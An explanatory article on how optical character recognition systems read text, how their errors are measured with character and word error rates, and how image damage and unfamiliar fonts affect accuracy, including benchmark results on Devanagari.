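# Reliability of optical character recognition on clear text, degraded text and unfamiliar fonts

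## How machines read characters and how their mistakes are counted

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of text into characters that a computer can store, search and edit. Libraries use it on scanned books, companies on invoices, and border officials on passports. Any system that performs OCR is called a recogniser. Modern recognisers learn from example images paired with the text they contain. They make few mistakes on clear text in common fonts, but many more when the image is damaged or the letterforms are unfamiliar.

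A character is an abstract unit of writing, such as the small letter a. A glyph is the drawn shape of a character in a particular font, and a font is a set of such shapes in one style. In Times New Roman the small a has a hook over a closed bowl; in Futura it is a plain bowl with a stem. Readers recognise both as the same letter without noticing the difference. A recogniser has to map many glyphs to one character while distinguishing glyphs that look almost the same, such as capital O and zero.

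### Fonts made for machines

Early machines avoided most of this problem because they read very few glyphs. They worked by template matching. The machine held a photographic negative of every character it could read, projected the printed character onto each negative in turn, and chose the one that let the least light through. A template made for one font fits another badly, so every new font required a new set of templates. In 1954 the Diamond Ordnance Fuze Laboratories, a US military laboratory, built a prototype that read typewriting in a single style at one character per minute. Most early commercial machines, which read one or two fonts, cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million, according to Suen's *Optical Character Recognition in Information Processing*.

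Standards bodies responded by changing the print, and the best-known result is the font OCR-A. According to the American National Standards Institute's *American National Standard Character Set for Optical Character Recognition (OCR-A)* (1981), the font began in 1961 with only digits. The 1966 version had 57 characters, including capital letters, and small letters were added in 1974. Vice's *How Computers Learned to Read* quotes a 1999 guide to OCR on why such fonts suit machines. Ordinary typefaces descend from medieval penmanship and have thick verticals and thin horizontals, while OCR-A has strokes of even width and exaggerates the difference between O and 0 or 1 and l. Each extra character a machine has to recognize adds another possible wrong answer, and the standard warned buyers that reading more characters than a job required could lower performance.

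Recognisers that could read many fonts came into commercial use in the late 1960s and the 1970s. One way to build them was to compare features such as closed loops, crossings and stroke directions instead of whole shapes. These features vary less from font to font than the full outline does.

### One character at a time

The oldest of the three main designs classifies isolated characters. The program finds the lines on the page, cuts each line into pieces that should each hold one character, scales the pieces to a standard size, and compares each with stored templates or features. It outputs the label of the best match.

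The program uses knowledge of language only after that comparison, if at all, when it replaces an unlikely reading using a dictionary or a table of common letter sequences. The classifier returns one character from a fixed list for each piece the program cuts from the text. If an r and an n touch and the program leaves them in one piece, even a classifier that recognizes single letters well cannot return "rn" and will probably return "m". Faded print causes the opposite problem, because the classifier receives a broken letter as two pieces.

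### One line at a time

A line recogniser is a network that reads one cropped line of text at a time and outputs the characters in order, without first cutting the line into separate characters. The open-source programs Tesseract and Kraken are examples. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) describes a version for single words in photographs, with stages typical of line recognisers.

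Their program scales every image to a height of 32 pixels. Convolutional layers, which are banks of small learned filters, pass over the image and respond to local shapes. They produce a list of numbers for each vertical strip of the image. Recurrent layers then process the strips in both directions, so the result for each strip also depends on the strips around it. This helps with wide letters, which spread over several strips, and with pairs such as "il", which are easier to tell apart when the network can compare their heights. For each strip, the network outputs a probability for every character in its alphabet.

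That might leave thirty predictions for a five-letter word, with no record of which strips belong to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced the method, and OCR adopted it from speech recognition, according to the survey *Scene Text Detection and Recognition* (2018). CTC adds a blank label to the alphabet, which stands for no character. To turn the strip labels into text, the program merges identical neighbours and then deletes the blanks. In an example from Shi and colleagues, with a hyphen for the blank, `--hh-e-l-ll-oo--` becomes "hello". Without the blank between the l's, the result would be "helo".

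Many different rows collapse to the same word. The probability of one row is the product of its strip probabilities, and CTC defines the probability of a word as the sum of the probabilities of all the rows that collapse to it. Training raises that sum for the correct text, so each example needs only an image and its transcription, not the position of each letter. The sum can be computed quickly because partial rows that have reached the same point in the text at the same strip can share the rest of the calculation. Adding up the rows one by one would be impractical because there are so many of them. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, puts the number at almost 10^40 for 100 strips and 50 characters.

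Programs often read text by taking the most likely label in each strip and collapsing the result. This usually works, but it can fail when the probability of an answer is spread across several rows of labels. Hannun gives an example with three strips in which b-b-b is the most likely single row, but a-a-a and a-a-blank, which both collapse to "a", are more likely combined. The program then outputs "b" even though "a" is the better answer.

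This design makes little use of language knowledge. Given the image, CTC treats each strip's label as independent of the others, so choosing a q does nothing to raise the probability of a u after it. The recurrent layers can still pick up some spelling regularities because they draw on neighbouring strips. A separate language model can also multiply its probability into the score, or a word list can restrict the answers. When Shi and colleagues' program uses a list of 50,000 words, it first reads the image without the list. It then considers only listed words within a few edits of that reading and chooses the one most probable given the image, so it cannot correctly read a surname missing from the list.

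The length of the output is also limited, because each character needs at least one strip. The text must follow the image from one end to the other. A line recogniser may produce nonsense when a line is illegible, but it cannot produce more characters than there are strips.

### One token at a time

A vision-language model (VLM) encodes an image as a sequence of vectors, and its decoder then writes text one token at a time, as a language model does. A token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step, the decoder uses the image vectors and everything it has already written to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks one and appends it. It stops when it produces an end marker or reaches its output limit. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) compared ten recognisers on the script used for Hindi, and describes several recent OCR models as having an encoder that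 compresses the image heavily and a large language model as decoder. Such a model can take a whole page as input without a separate program to crop the lines.

The difference from CTC shows in the probabilities. For a row of strip labels a and for a text made of tokens t, they are:

CTC: p(a1 | image) × p(a2 | image) × p(a3 | image) × …

VLM: p(t1 | image) × p(t2 | t1, image) × p(t3 | t1, t2, image) × …

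A VLM uses its knowledge of language at every step. Once the decoder has written "the corner shop is", the words "open" and "closed" are likely continuations even if the print is too faint to read. This is due to its language prior, the probabilities a recogniser assigns to possible text before taking the image into account. The prior can help restore a damaged word, but it can also produce a plausible word that was never on the page.

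A VLM's design does not tie the length of its output to the width of the image, so the model can skip a paragraph or add one. It can also fall into a repetition loop, writing the same text until it reaches its output limit, so some decoders have a rule against repeated sequences.

### Character and word error rates

To score a recogniser, evaluators compare its output with a correct transcription. They find the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other, known as the Levenshtein distance. The edits are substitutions (S), deletions (D), where the recogniser dropped a character, and insertions (I), where it added one. With N as the number of characters in the true text, the character error rate is

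CER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) is the same formula with words in place of characters.

Suppose the true line is "the corner shop is closed" and the recogniser outputs "thc comer shop isclosed." The true line has 25 characters, counting spaces. Reading "e" as "c" is one substitution. Reading "rn" as "m" counts as a substitution and a deletion, although it was a single misreading. The lost space is another deletion, and the added full stop, perhaps a misread speck of dirt, is an insertion. That makes S = 2, D = 2 and I = 1, so the CER is 5/25, or 20%.

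Of the five true words, only "shop" was read correctly. "The" and "corner" count as substitutions, and the run-together "isclosed." counts as one substitution and one deletion. The WER is therefore 4/5, or 80%.

The gap is large because one wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong. WER therefore usually exceeds CER, as *Text Extraction and Retrieval from Smartphone Screenshots* (2018) also points out. If each character independently had the same probability e of being wrong, a five-letter word would contain an error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^5.

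| CER | Five-letter words with an error | Ten-letter words with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

*OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) cites bands that Holley drew up in 2009 from Australian newspaper digitisation, which rate a CER of 1–2% as good, 2–10% as average and above 10% as poor. If character errors are independent, text rated "average" has errors in about 10–40% of its five-letter words.

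Real errors cluster, so the table is only a guide. A stain may destroy one word and leave the next untouched. In a text of 200 five-letter words, ten wrong characters give a CER of 1%, ignoring spaces. Those errors spoil 5% of the words if each falls in a different word, but only 1% if they all fall in two words.

### Scores above 100%, and averages that disagree

CER can exceed 100%, so it isn't always the percentage of characters that came out wrong, though people often read it that way. When a recogniser adds text, the insertions raise the numerator without changing N. If the image shows "shop" and the output is "shop shop shop", there are ten insertions against four true characters, and the CER is 250%. Accuracy, which *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) defines as 1 − CER, is then −150%. *A survey of modern optical character recognition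 techniques* (2014) explains that evaluators accept this because a denominator that stays fixed for a given document makes systems easy to compare. The survey also describes an alternative that takes output length into account and stays between 0 and 1.

A single CER score has no upper limit, so a few extreme failures can dominate the mean. If 98 of 100 lines have a CER of 1% and the other two have a CER of 4,000%, because the recogniser wrote forty extra lines' worth of text for each, the mean is 81% and the median, the middle value, is 1%. The median describes a typical line but hides the two failures, and the mean is far from the score of any line. Singh found such a split with DeepSeek-OCR, which had the best median and the worst mean on the same blurred images. Singh recommends reporting the median together with the share of samples whose CER exceeds 50%.

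The average error rate also depends on whether documents or characters are weighted equally. If a page of 2,000 characters has 20 errors and a caption of 20 characters has ten, averaging the two rates gives 25.5%, while dividing total errors by total characters gives 1.5%. The comparison of digitisation pipelines weights every document equally, which suits comparing results across different kinds of document. The pooled figure is the relevant one for the share of errors in a whole archive.

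### What counts as a mistake

Before scoring, evaluators usually normalise both texts, which means removing differences they have decided to ignore. In the line about the corner shop, ignoring punctuation removes the stray full stop and lowers the CER from 20% to 16%. Ignoring spaces as well leaves three errors in 21 characters, or 14.3%, although the recogniser's output is unchanged. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports that standard scoring tools differ in how they normalise the special characters of historical texts. It adds that some researchers count only unaccented letters and digits, which makes their results look better than they are. Counting punctuation can make results look worse than they are. Many of the apparent look-alike errors in Singh's comparison were differences of convention, such as a full stop for the danda, the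 upright stroke that ends a Hindi sentence.

The score also depends on what counts as one character. Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, can store é as a single code or as an e followed by an accent, so Singh converts all texts to one form before comparing them. In Devanagari, what a reader sees as one character may take several codes. If a recogniser gets one of those codes wrong, the whole visible character is wrong, but CER counted in codes still treats the other codes as correct and so understates the error.

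On whole pages, layout mistakes also raise the CER. If a program reads straight across two newspaper columns, its text is in the wrong order and the CER is high, even if every letter is correct. *The Character Error Vector* (2026) proposes a way to separate layout errors from recognition errors. It compares counts of each character, ignoring order. This is done once with the recogniser working on the correct text regions and once with it working on the regions the software found. Errors in the first test come from misreading characters, and comparing the two tests shows how much faulty layout contributed.

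### The training distribution

An error rate also depends on how closely the test images resemble the recogniser's training images. The training distribution is the range of fonts, image conditions and texts that the training examples came from. Shi and colleagues trained their network on 8 million computer-generated word images and then tested it, with no further training, on photographs of real signs and other text. It read them well, so a recogniser can read images it was not trained on. However, they describe the artificial images as highly realistic, and in that sense the test images were close to the training distribution.

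A font is unseen for a particular recogniser if that recogniser's training examples did not include it. An unseen font may be easy or hard to read. Some engines built around Arial and Times New Roman, for example, cannot read OCR-A, which was designed for machines to read.

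## What theory predicts for damaged text and for unfamiliar fonts

When an engine built around Arial fails on a clean page of OCR-A, the page still contains all the information needed to read it. The letters are sharp and easy to tell apart, but the engine applies the wrong rule to them. If water damage has washed away the ink that distinguished two letters, however, no rule can recover that information. Both problems raise the character error rate (CER), but theory predicts different mistakes and different remedies for each.

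### Telling e from c by one measurement

The difference is easy to calculate for a toy recogniser that tells e from c. It measures only the darkness of the band across the middle of the letter, where an e has its crossbar, on a scale from 0 (white) to 1 (black). In the fonts the recogniser learned from, e averages 0.8 and c averages 0.2. Individual letters follow a normal distribution around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two letters are equally common, so the best rule is to output e above the halfway point of 0.5 and c below it. Each average is six standard deviations from this boundary, so the recogniser makes about one mistake in a billion letters.

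If noise raises the standard deviation to 0.3 without changing the averages, the boundary is one standard deviation from each average, and about 16% of letters fall on the wrong side of it. Moving the boundary does not help. With the boundary at 0.4, the recogniser would misread only 9% of the e's but 25% of the c's, or 17% overall.

Suppose the scan is perfect but the font is new. Its e has a thin crossbar and averages 0.45, with the original standard deviation of 0.05, while its c still averages 0.2. The recogniser reads about 84% of the e's as c.

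| Situation | e read as c | c read as e | Average error with the best boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, familiar font | almost never | almost never | almost none |
| Noise | 16% | 16% | 16% (boundary 0.5) |
| New font | 84% | almost never | 0.6% (boundary 0.325) |

The recogniser also assigns very high confidence to its mistakes in the new font. A reading of 0.45 is seven standard deviations from the old average for e and five from the average for c. The ratio between the two bell curves at that point is exp((7² − 5²)/2), or exp(12), so the reading is roughly 160,000 times as likely for c as for e under the old model. The confidence is high even though 0.45 would be extremely rare for either letter, because the calculation only compares the two letters with each other.

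### The error floor

The 16% is an example of the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible rule. That rule picks the most probable character for every image, and it fails whenever the true character was one of the others:

Bayes error = average over images of (1 − probability of the most probable character)

*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) describes the Bayes error rate as the fundamental limit on the accuracy of any machine learning model. More training or a larger network does not lower it. A human reader given only the same image faces the same limit.

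The error floor depends on what the recogniser measures. If the toy recogniser had a second measurement, independent of the first and equally good, its floor would drop from 16% to about 8%. A real letter has hundreds of pixels, so the floor becomes high only when damage spoils many clues at once.

Some recognition errors can be unavoidable even on clean print. Ho (2003), in *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, points out that the small letter l and the numeral 1 have the same shape in many fonts, so only context can separate them. Baird (1990), in *Anatomy of a Page Reader*, tested a classifier on isolated characters in 39 font styles and did not count "arguably-inevitable" confusions, such as O with 0, as errors. By that count, the classifier's first choice was right 99.19% of the time.

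Nobody can calculate the Bayes error of real scans exactly, because it depends on unknown probabilities. Simulation avoids this problem by generating images from known probabilities. *Large-scale simulation studies in image pattern recognition* used several million simulated characters to estimate the Bayes error for specific recognition problems. In a related study from AT&T Bell Laboratories, *Asymptotic accuracy of two-class discrimination*, three dissimilar classifiers were trained on an unlimited supply of defective images of two characters that are hard to tell apart. All three reached 99.9% accuracy, with no statistically significant difference between them. The paper cites this as evidence that training data had been the dominant influence on accuracy. The result is also consistent with a Bayes error of about 0.1%, although the three classifiers could instead share a weakness.

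### Simulating damage

These studies need an explicit degradation model, which is a recipe for adding damage such as blur, fading or low resolution to clean images of text in controlled amounts. Baird's generator takes one or more images of a symbol and produces as many distorted copies as the user wants. One person used it to build a classifier for two Tibetan fonts, each with over 400 symbols, in less than two weeks, after picking out one sample image per symbol.

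A patent text, *Methods and Apparatus for Image Analysis*, describes a generator with essentially the same parameters as Baird's and gives settings suited to character recognition:

| Parameter | What it varies | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Pixels available per character | 5 to 14 point type at 300 pixels per inch |
| Blur | Spread of ink into its surroundings | mean 0.7 pixels, standard deviation 0.3 |
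| Threshold | Darkness at which a pixel counts as black | mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.04 |
| Speckle | Sensitivity of the scanner's sensors | mean 0.125, standard deviation 0.04 |
| Jitter | Position of the sensors | mean 0.2 pixels, standard deviation 0.1 |
| Skew | Rotation of the character | mean 0°, standard deviation 1.4° |
| Width | Horizontal stretching | 0.85 to 1.15 times |
| Height | Vertical stretching | mean 1, standard deviation 0.05 |
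| Baseline | Height above the line of text | mean 0, standard deviation 0.06 of the type size |
| Kerning | Horizontal shift against the pixel grid | up to half a pixel either way |

Some of these settings come from measurements. Skew had a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees across more than 1,000 pages that people placed on a flatbed scanner with ordinary care, and the setting in the table is twice that.

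Blur and thresholding can turn one letter into another. Blur spreads a stroke's darkness into the white around it, so thin strokes become grey. Thresholding then makes every pixel black or white. At the average blur, a threshold of 0.25 is just low enough to keep a one-pixel-wide stroke unbroken. A higher threshold or more blur can break the stroke, and an e without its crossbar looks like a c. If the threshold is too low, the grey between neighbouring letters turns black, and an r can join the n beside it.

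Kanungo, Haralick and colleagues (2000), in *A Statistical, Nonparametric Methodology for Document Degradation Model Validation*, proposed a model with six parameters. It describes the pattern of damaged pixels and leaves out the physics of the scanner. The program first computes the distance d from every pixel to the edge of the character. It then flips pixels at random, with probabilities that the documentation of Gamera, a software toolkit for document analysis, gives as:

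black to white: a0 × exp(−a × d²) + η

white to black: b0 × exp(−b × d²) + η

The parameters a0 and b0 set the amount of damage at the edge, and a and b set how quickly it falls off with distance. η adds the same small chance of a flip to every pixel. Finally, the program applies a morphological closing, which fills gaps too narrow for a disk of diameter k. This imitates how a scanner's optics make neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

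One of the paper's illustrations uses a0 = 1 and a = 2. If η is zero, a black pixel next to the edge flips with probability 13.5%, and a pixel one step further in flips with probability 0.03%. A thick stem therefore loses pixels along its sides but survives. In a crossbar one pixel thick, every pixel is next to the edge, so one that is ten pixels long keeps all its pixels only 23% of the time, before the closing step repairs some of the gaps.

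Kanungo and colleagues criticise Baird's approach because it damages isolated characters, so neighbouring letters cannot merge and letter frequencies do not match those of real text. Their program damages whole typeset pages whose correct text is known exactly.

Simulated damage is useful only if it resembles real damage, and researchers disagree about how to check that. *Validation of document image defect models for optical character recognition* accepts a model if the OCR errors it causes are effectively indistinguishable from real ones. Kanungo and colleagues object that this tests the model and the recogniser together. For example, if the recogniser filters out specks, the test cannot show that the model adds too many. They instead compare the images directly. Their test measures the distance between a set of real damaged characters and a set of simulated ones, then repeatedly shuffles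 the characters and divides them into two new sets to see how often chance produces a distance as large. A model can pass and still be wrong if there is too little data to expose the difference. The simpler check on OCR errors may be enough to predict a particular recogniser's error rate, but it gives little assurance about other recognisers.

Degradation models reproduce little of the variation between fonts. According to the patent text, the width setting also imitates condensed and expanded versions of a font, but no setting in the table turns the hooked a of Times into the plain bowl of Futura. Training a recogniser on damaged copies of one font therefore doesn't teach it the letter shapes of other fonts, however many copies are used.

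### When the font is new

*Adaptive and Interactive Approaches to Document Analysis* (Nagy and Veeramachaneni, 2008) explains that the classical theory of recognition assumes training and test patterns are independent samples from the same distributions. An unseen font violates that assumption, so good results on the training fonts don't guarantee good results on the new one.

One such violation is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same (p(image) changes and p(character | image) does not). A new font is an example if the recogniser's input is the whole image. An e with a thin crossbar is still an e, even if the training set contained none.

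The toy recogniser fits less well, because it reduces each image to one number. It was trained to classify a reading of 0.45 as c, but in the new font that reading means e. Because it discards the rest of the image, a change in the inputs becomes a change in the right answer for a given reading.

Adding the new font to the training examples would fix this problem, because the boundary would move to about 0.325 and the old e's, at 0.8, would still be far above it. But another font might have a c whose ends curl round until they almost meet, so that c averages 0.45 and e averages 0.8. A reading of 0.45 would then mean e in one font and c in the other. No boundary can handle both, so the recogniser would need either a better measurement or a way to tell which font it is reading.

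Even in an unfamiliar font, a document usually contains enough information to identify its letters. Nagy and Veeramachaneni describe a demonstration in which researchers sorted a document's characters into groups by shape, then worked out which letter each group stood for, as if solving a substitution cipher. The method used no prior knowledge of what any letter looks like. Given enough text, it should work on almost any font whose letters stay distinct, but it cannot recover letters that damage has made identical.

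### Using the fact that a page keeps one font

A page normally keeps one font for long stretches, so the shape of each letter gives information about the shapes of the others. If an n has no serifs, the h won't either. Nagy and Veeramachaneni call this consistency of shape "style", a term that also covers handwriting and the quirks of a particular printer.

The two fonts in which a reading of 0.45 stands for different letters show how much this can help. In one, c averages 0.2 and e 0.45; in the other, c averages 0.45 and e 0.8. If the fonts are equally common and we ignore the small scatter around the averages, half of all letters give a reading of 0.45. A recogniser that takes letters one at a time can do no better than chance on these, so it gets 25% of all letters wrong. If it can use the fact that two letters share a font, a neighbour at 0.8 shows that the letter at 0.45 is a c. Only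 pairs with both readings at 0.45 remain ambiguous, and the error rate falls to 12.5%. With four letters from the same font, it is about 3%.

Sarkar and Nagy (2000), in *Classification of style-constrained pattern-fields*, give the best rule for this situation. For two letters with measurements x1 and x2, it chooses the pair of labels with the highest value of

P(labels) × sum over fonts of [P(font) × p(x1 | first label, font) × p(x2 | second label, font)]

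A recogniser that works one letter at a time averages over the fonts separately for each letter, so it in effect allows the first letter to be in Times and the second in Futura. In simulations where one letter in one font matched the other letter in the other font, reading both letters together as a pair in the same font cut the share of pairs containing an error from 45.1% to 38.5%.

Sarkar and Nagy also report results on printed digits in six fonts. A classifier that read digits one at a time got 19.8% wrong, or 14.2% when it was told the font. Reading four digits together, on the assumption that they shared an unknown font, gave an error rate of 14.9%, so this assumption provided most of the benefit of knowing the font. In *Style consistent classification of isogenous patterns*, Sarkar and Nagy (2005) report a reduction in errors of nearly 25% on printed digits, which matches these figures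 and may come from the same experiment. They add that longer groups help more because the extra digits reveal more about the font.

All of this applies only to fonts the classifier has learned. For other fonts, a recogniser can try to adapt as it reads. Baird and Nagy (1994), in *Self-correcting 100-font classifier*, built a classifier that retrains itself on the page it is reading, using its own first readings as labels. Over 6.4 million simulated images, this reduced errors by a factor of 2.5 on average and helped with 95 of 100 typefaces. The classifier could already read each of the 100 moderately well, so the result shows the value of specialising in one typeface but is weaker evidence about completely new typefaces.

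A recogniser can learn from labels that are often wrong. On a page with equal numbers of e's and c's, in the font whose e averages 0.45, the toy recogniser at first reads 84% of the e's as c. It then averages the letters it labelled e, averages those it labelled c, and puts a new boundary halfway between the two averages, at about 0.42. With this boundary it misreads 25% of the e's. A second round reduces this to 3%, and a third to less than 1%.

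The same procedure can also move the boundary in the wrong direction. If e averaged 0.35 in the new font, a page with 200 of each letter would probably contain no e above 0.5. The recogniser would label everything c, raise its average for c to 0.275, keep its old average of 0.8 for e, and move the boundary up to 0.54, further from the e's. Nagy and Veeramachaneni warn that adaptive classifiers can drift in this way and never recover. They suggest testing such classifiers periodically on known text and resetting them if the error rate is too high. They also note that adaptation in commercial OCR seldom extends beyond a page, or about 2,000 characters.

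### When language outweighs the image

A recogniser with a language prior has another source of evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying odds:

final odds = odds from the language prior × odds from the image

Suppose the printed text is "the ear needs cleaning" and the prior favours "car" by 10 to 1. If the image favours e over c by 20 to 1, the final odds are 2 to 1 for "ear", and the recogniser gets it right. If the image favours e by only 2 to 1, the final odds are 5 to 1 for "car". In the noisy version of the toy recogniser, these image ratios correspond to crossbar readings of about 0.95 and 0.60, both on the correct side of the old boundary.

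The prior still helps on average. If it is accurate, so that "car" is the right word ten times out of eleven, the noisy recogniser's overall error rate falls from 16% to 6.5%. Context lowers the minimum possible error rate by supplying information that the image lacks. However, most of the remaining errors fall on the rarer word. The recogniser now misreads "ear" 56% of the time and "car" less than 2% of the time, so anyone searching a badly scanned medical archive for "ear" would do better without the prior. On clean text in a familiar font, the same prior has almost no effect, because it only moves the boundary from 0.50 to 0.51.

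An ordinary prior also does little to correct errors in the new font. If the image model's likelihood ratio is 160,000 to 1 for c over the correct letter, prior odds of 10 to 1 for the correct letter still leave odds of 16,000 to 1 against it.

A system's design determines how far the prior can make the output differ from what is on the page. Baird's page reader used dictionaries only to filter words that its shape analysis had already proposed, and if a dictionary rejected all of them, the program kept the list unchanged. A VLM has no such list to limit its choice of words. It also does not store a prior and an image score as separate numbers, so the multiplication is only an idealised account of what it does. How much it actually relies on language has to be measured, which researchers have done by removing the help that language gives.

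### Predictions, and where the simple model fails

Noise makes the toy recogniser read e as c and c as e equally often. Its mistakes suggest that damaged text should produce many different confusions, meaning particular substitutions that recur, and that many of them should run in both directions. They also suggest that an unseen font should produce a few confusions that affect most instances of a letter and run mainly one way. Experimenters have measured a confusion between e and c in Times.

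The remedies should differ as well. A sharper scan should reduce errors from damage but barely reduce errors from an unseen font. Training on samples of the new font should remove most of the font errors. Training on more damaged text should stop helping as the error rate nears the floor. Where the image is weak and the language prior is strong, the wrong words should fit the sentence, which makes them hard for a proofreader to notice.

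Real damage is not always symmetrical noise. Fading can lower the average for e from 0.8 to 0.45, the same as in the new font, and the recogniser will then make the same one-sided mistake even in a font it knows. Training on faded pages would prevent most of these mistakes. *Modeling Image Degradations for Improving OCR* (2008) links specific kinds of degradation to common OCR errors, so a systematic confusion does not prove that the font caused it.

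A recogniser's confidence is also an unreliable guide to the cause of an error, because any mismatch with its training data, whether in the font or the damage, can make it extremely confident in a wrong answer. At a reading of 0.45, for example, a recogniser that had learned to expect the noise would favour c by only 1.4 to 1, while one trained only on clean letters would favour it by 160,000 to 1.

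The toy recogniser also receives its letters already separated, so it leaves out errors such as r and n merging into m. A modern network draws boundaries through a space of many features instead of using bell curves around two averages, and training does little to fix where those boundaries run in regions without examples. Ho notes that when samples are too sparse, a classifier's decisions on unseen cases can be largely arbitrary. Theory therefore cannot predict which letters of a new font will cause trouble, or whether any will. If the new e had averaged 0.6 instead of 0.45, the toy recogniser would have misread only about 2% of the e's, with no training on the font.

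## Experiments that damage the image and keep the text the same

An old, badly scanned report may contain rare words, formulas or an odd typeface, so the scan may cause only some of the recognition errors. To measure the effect of image damage separately, experimenters have a recogniser read the same text from a clean image and from a damaged one, so that only the image changes.

### Adding noise to clean copies of archive pages

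Hartley and Crumpton (1999), in *Quality of OCR for Degraded Text Images*, used this method on pages from the archive of Los Alamos National Laboratory, many of which had broken or faint characters. They wanted to predict how many words would fail on a page, because that determines the cost of correcting the text by hand. They ran each page through Adobe Capture, a commercial program that flags whole words it may have misread. They then corrected every error and saved the result as a new image, which gave them a perfect copy of the page.

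Next they damaged the copy by thickening the edges of the characters at random by about a pixel, as a photocopier does, and scattering 150 white blobs over the page. Most blobs landed on blank paper, but 20 to 40 of them broke a character. On the ten pages tested, the damaged copies had roughly as many suspect words as the originals. Two simple kinds of noise were therefore enough to make the copies about as hard for this program to read as the real pages.

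Predicting failures from the image alone worked less well. Hartley and Crumpton counted very small clusters of black pixels, which suggest broken characters, and very large ones, which suggest characters that touch. They fitted a formula to the original pages and applied it to the damaged copies. The predictions followed the general trend, but the correlation was poor. Hartley and Crumpton cite the small sample as a reason and guess that statistics about characters do not suit a program that evaluates whole words. Suspect words are also only a rough measure of errors, since Capture flagged many words it had read correctly and failed to flag a few it had misread.

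### Mild damage and rare disasters

Singh ran a larger experiment of this kind on Devanagari, rendering 100 Hindi sentences in five fonts at a type size of 40 pixels. Singh then made three damaged copies of each clean image. One was blurred with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 pixels, one had noise on 6% of its pixels, and one was shrunk to 45% of its size and enlarged again, which lowered its resolution. Singh tested all ten recognisers on the clean images, but only the six run locally on the damaged ones. The table gives total errors divided by total characters.

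| Recogniser | Clean | Noise | Blur | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 2.82% | 2.97% | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.35% | 2.42% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.44% | 1.32% | 1.56% | 1.62% |
| olmOCR-7B | 3.92% | 3.23% | 3.37% | 3.43% |
| Unlimited-OCR | 3.20% | 4.17% | 6.14% | 4.49% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 3.58% | 3.43% | 111.8% | 51.9% |

The first four hardly changed. olmOCR did slightly better on every damaged set than on the clean one, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably due to chance. The damage was too mild to bring these recognisers near the error floor.

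DeepSeek-OCR is the exception. Its median CER under blur was only 1.5%, but two of the 100 sentences had a CER above 50%. In the worst case, it got stuck repeating itself and wrote 71.6 times as much text as the sentence contained. The extra text alone gives that sentence a CER of at least 7,060%, which adds about 71 percentage points to the unweighted average over 100 sentences. That average was 73.65%, so this one sentence accounts for nearly all of it. The figure in the table is higher because it gives longer sentences more weight, and this one must have been longer than average.

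EasyOCR cannot fail in this way because it is a line recogniser, so the width of the image limits the length of its output. DeepSeek-OCR and Unlimited-OCR are VLMs and have no such limit. However, Unlimited-OCR's decoder has a rule against repeating sequences, and the model's longest output under blur was 3.8 times the true length.

It is less clear why blur triggered the loops and noise did not. The reason may be that blur and low resolution remove fine detail, whereas noise on 6% of the pixels leaves most edges in place. But there were only two catastrophic failures under blur and three at low resolution. Two failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so the experiment shows that the failure occurs but gives only a rough idea of how often.

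Singh also sorted the errors on the clean images by type. EasyOCR made 197 errors, of which 69 involved numerals, often because it wrote Latin digits for Devanagari ones. The VLMs made few numeral errors but made more errors with the structure of the script. Unlimited-OCR made 68 errors on conjuncts (consonants joined into one shape), 48 on the nukta (a dot that changes a consonant) and 44 on vowel signs, compared with 3, 4 and 13 for EasyOCR. Different systems confused some of the same look-alike pairs, such as the letters for ba and va. These counts come from clean text, so they don't test the prediction that damage produces many different confusions in both directions.

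Singh trained a small language model to correct EasyOCR's output, using 6,000 pairs of EasyOCR readings and true texts. Because the two systems make different errors, the model reduced EasyOCR's CER on clean images from 2.82% to 2.62% but raised DeepSeek-OCR's from 3.58% to 5.62%. For EasyOCR, it also raised the CER on low-resolution images from 3.07% to 4.53%, although a second score based on matching short runs of characters and words improved in all four conditions.

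### From rendered sentences to real scans

The ten recognisers also read 300 real scans of printed Devanagari, and here the differences between them were far larger.

| Recogniser | CER on clean rendered text | Median CER on real scans | Real scans with CER above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.25% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.78% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral OCR | 1.87% | 0% | 8.0% |
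| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.44% | 0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.22% | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| EasyOCR | 2.82% | 16.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.35% | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| olmOCR-7B | 3.92% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| Unlimited-OCR | 3.20% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 3.58% | 100.0% | 89.0% |

The ranking changed as well. GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest CER on clean rendered text, but on the scans it fell behind Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model that runs on a single graphics card. DeepSeek-OCR failed on most scans. Its output averaged only 1.1 times the true length, so it was mostly producing wrong text of about the right length rather than looping.

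This can't all be attributed to image damage, because almost everything else changed at the same time. The scans come from historical Sanskrit books, while the rendered sentences were in Hindi, and some of the recognisers may not have been trained on the old type. The scans also show single words and short phrases instead of whole sentences, which Singh acknowledges puts models designed for full pages at a disadvantage. Shorter text also makes the error rates coarser. One wrong character in a six-character word gives a CER of 16.7%, which is EasyOCR's median.

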